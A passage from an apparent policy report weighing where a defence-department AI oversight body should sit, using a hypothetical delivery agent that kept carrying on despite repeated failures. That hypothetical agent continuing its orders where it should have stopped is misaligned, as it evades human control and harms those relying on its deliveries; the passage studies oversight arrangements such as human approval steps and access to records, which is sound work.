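In this design the body reports to the Deputy Secretary, and two of its staff sit in the AI office with access to the agent's records. When they see the three failures, they tell the engineers and the Deputy Secretary's staff the same day. The engineers can add a human approval step that week, while the Deputy Secretary considers whether other commands need one too. For the wider warning, the staff could use the office's list of AI uses to find the affected agents, and the Deputy Secretary could issue the rule.

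This arrangement handles both versions of the case better than any single host. Its weak point is the AI office's control of the records. The office could slow the work by changing a database or letting an account expire, with no formal refusal for anyone to challenge. A written right of access would help, as would a monthly note to the Deputy Secretary listing requests unanswered for more than a week. The body would still need its own route to Congress.

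#### A contract held elsewhere

A contracted group could work for an office that has no targets for speeding up AI adoption. Hegseth's strategy applies to the whole department, so no office is entirely free of the pressure, but some have less to lose from a delay. There are three plausible candidates:

- The acquisition undersecretary has managed JASON's contract, and is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before the department fields it. But the same official buys weapons and has orders to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.
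- The policy undersecretary, according to Basumallik and colleagues, reviews autonomous weapons both before development and before fielding. That official would have a use for the findings but has less experience of managing technical studies.
- The operational test office exists to find faults, and would be the most natural customer if it had not lost so many of its staff.

In the hypothetical case, the contracted group would send its finding to one of these offices, which could not switch off the delivery agent itself and would have to ask the AI office or the Deputy Secretary to do it. The finding would be harder to suppress, but it would take longer to have an effect. A contract therefore suits the warning about a whole type of model, where a delay of a few weeks matters less and the evidence has to come from people who can risk being unpopular.

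#### Research at DARPA and advice from elsewhere

An advisory body could also act on the finding in two ways. It would immediately advise the Deputy Secretary to require human approval for the agent's orders, and it would ask DARPA to find out why the agent carried on. University teams could study the fault in simulation, and the body could later check whether their explanation matched the real delivery records.

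The risk is that an official treats the research as a reason to wait. DARPA might take two years to answer, and at the central estimate the agent would fail another 3,600 times in that time. The body should advise on what to do in the meantime and say what result from DARPA would change that advice.
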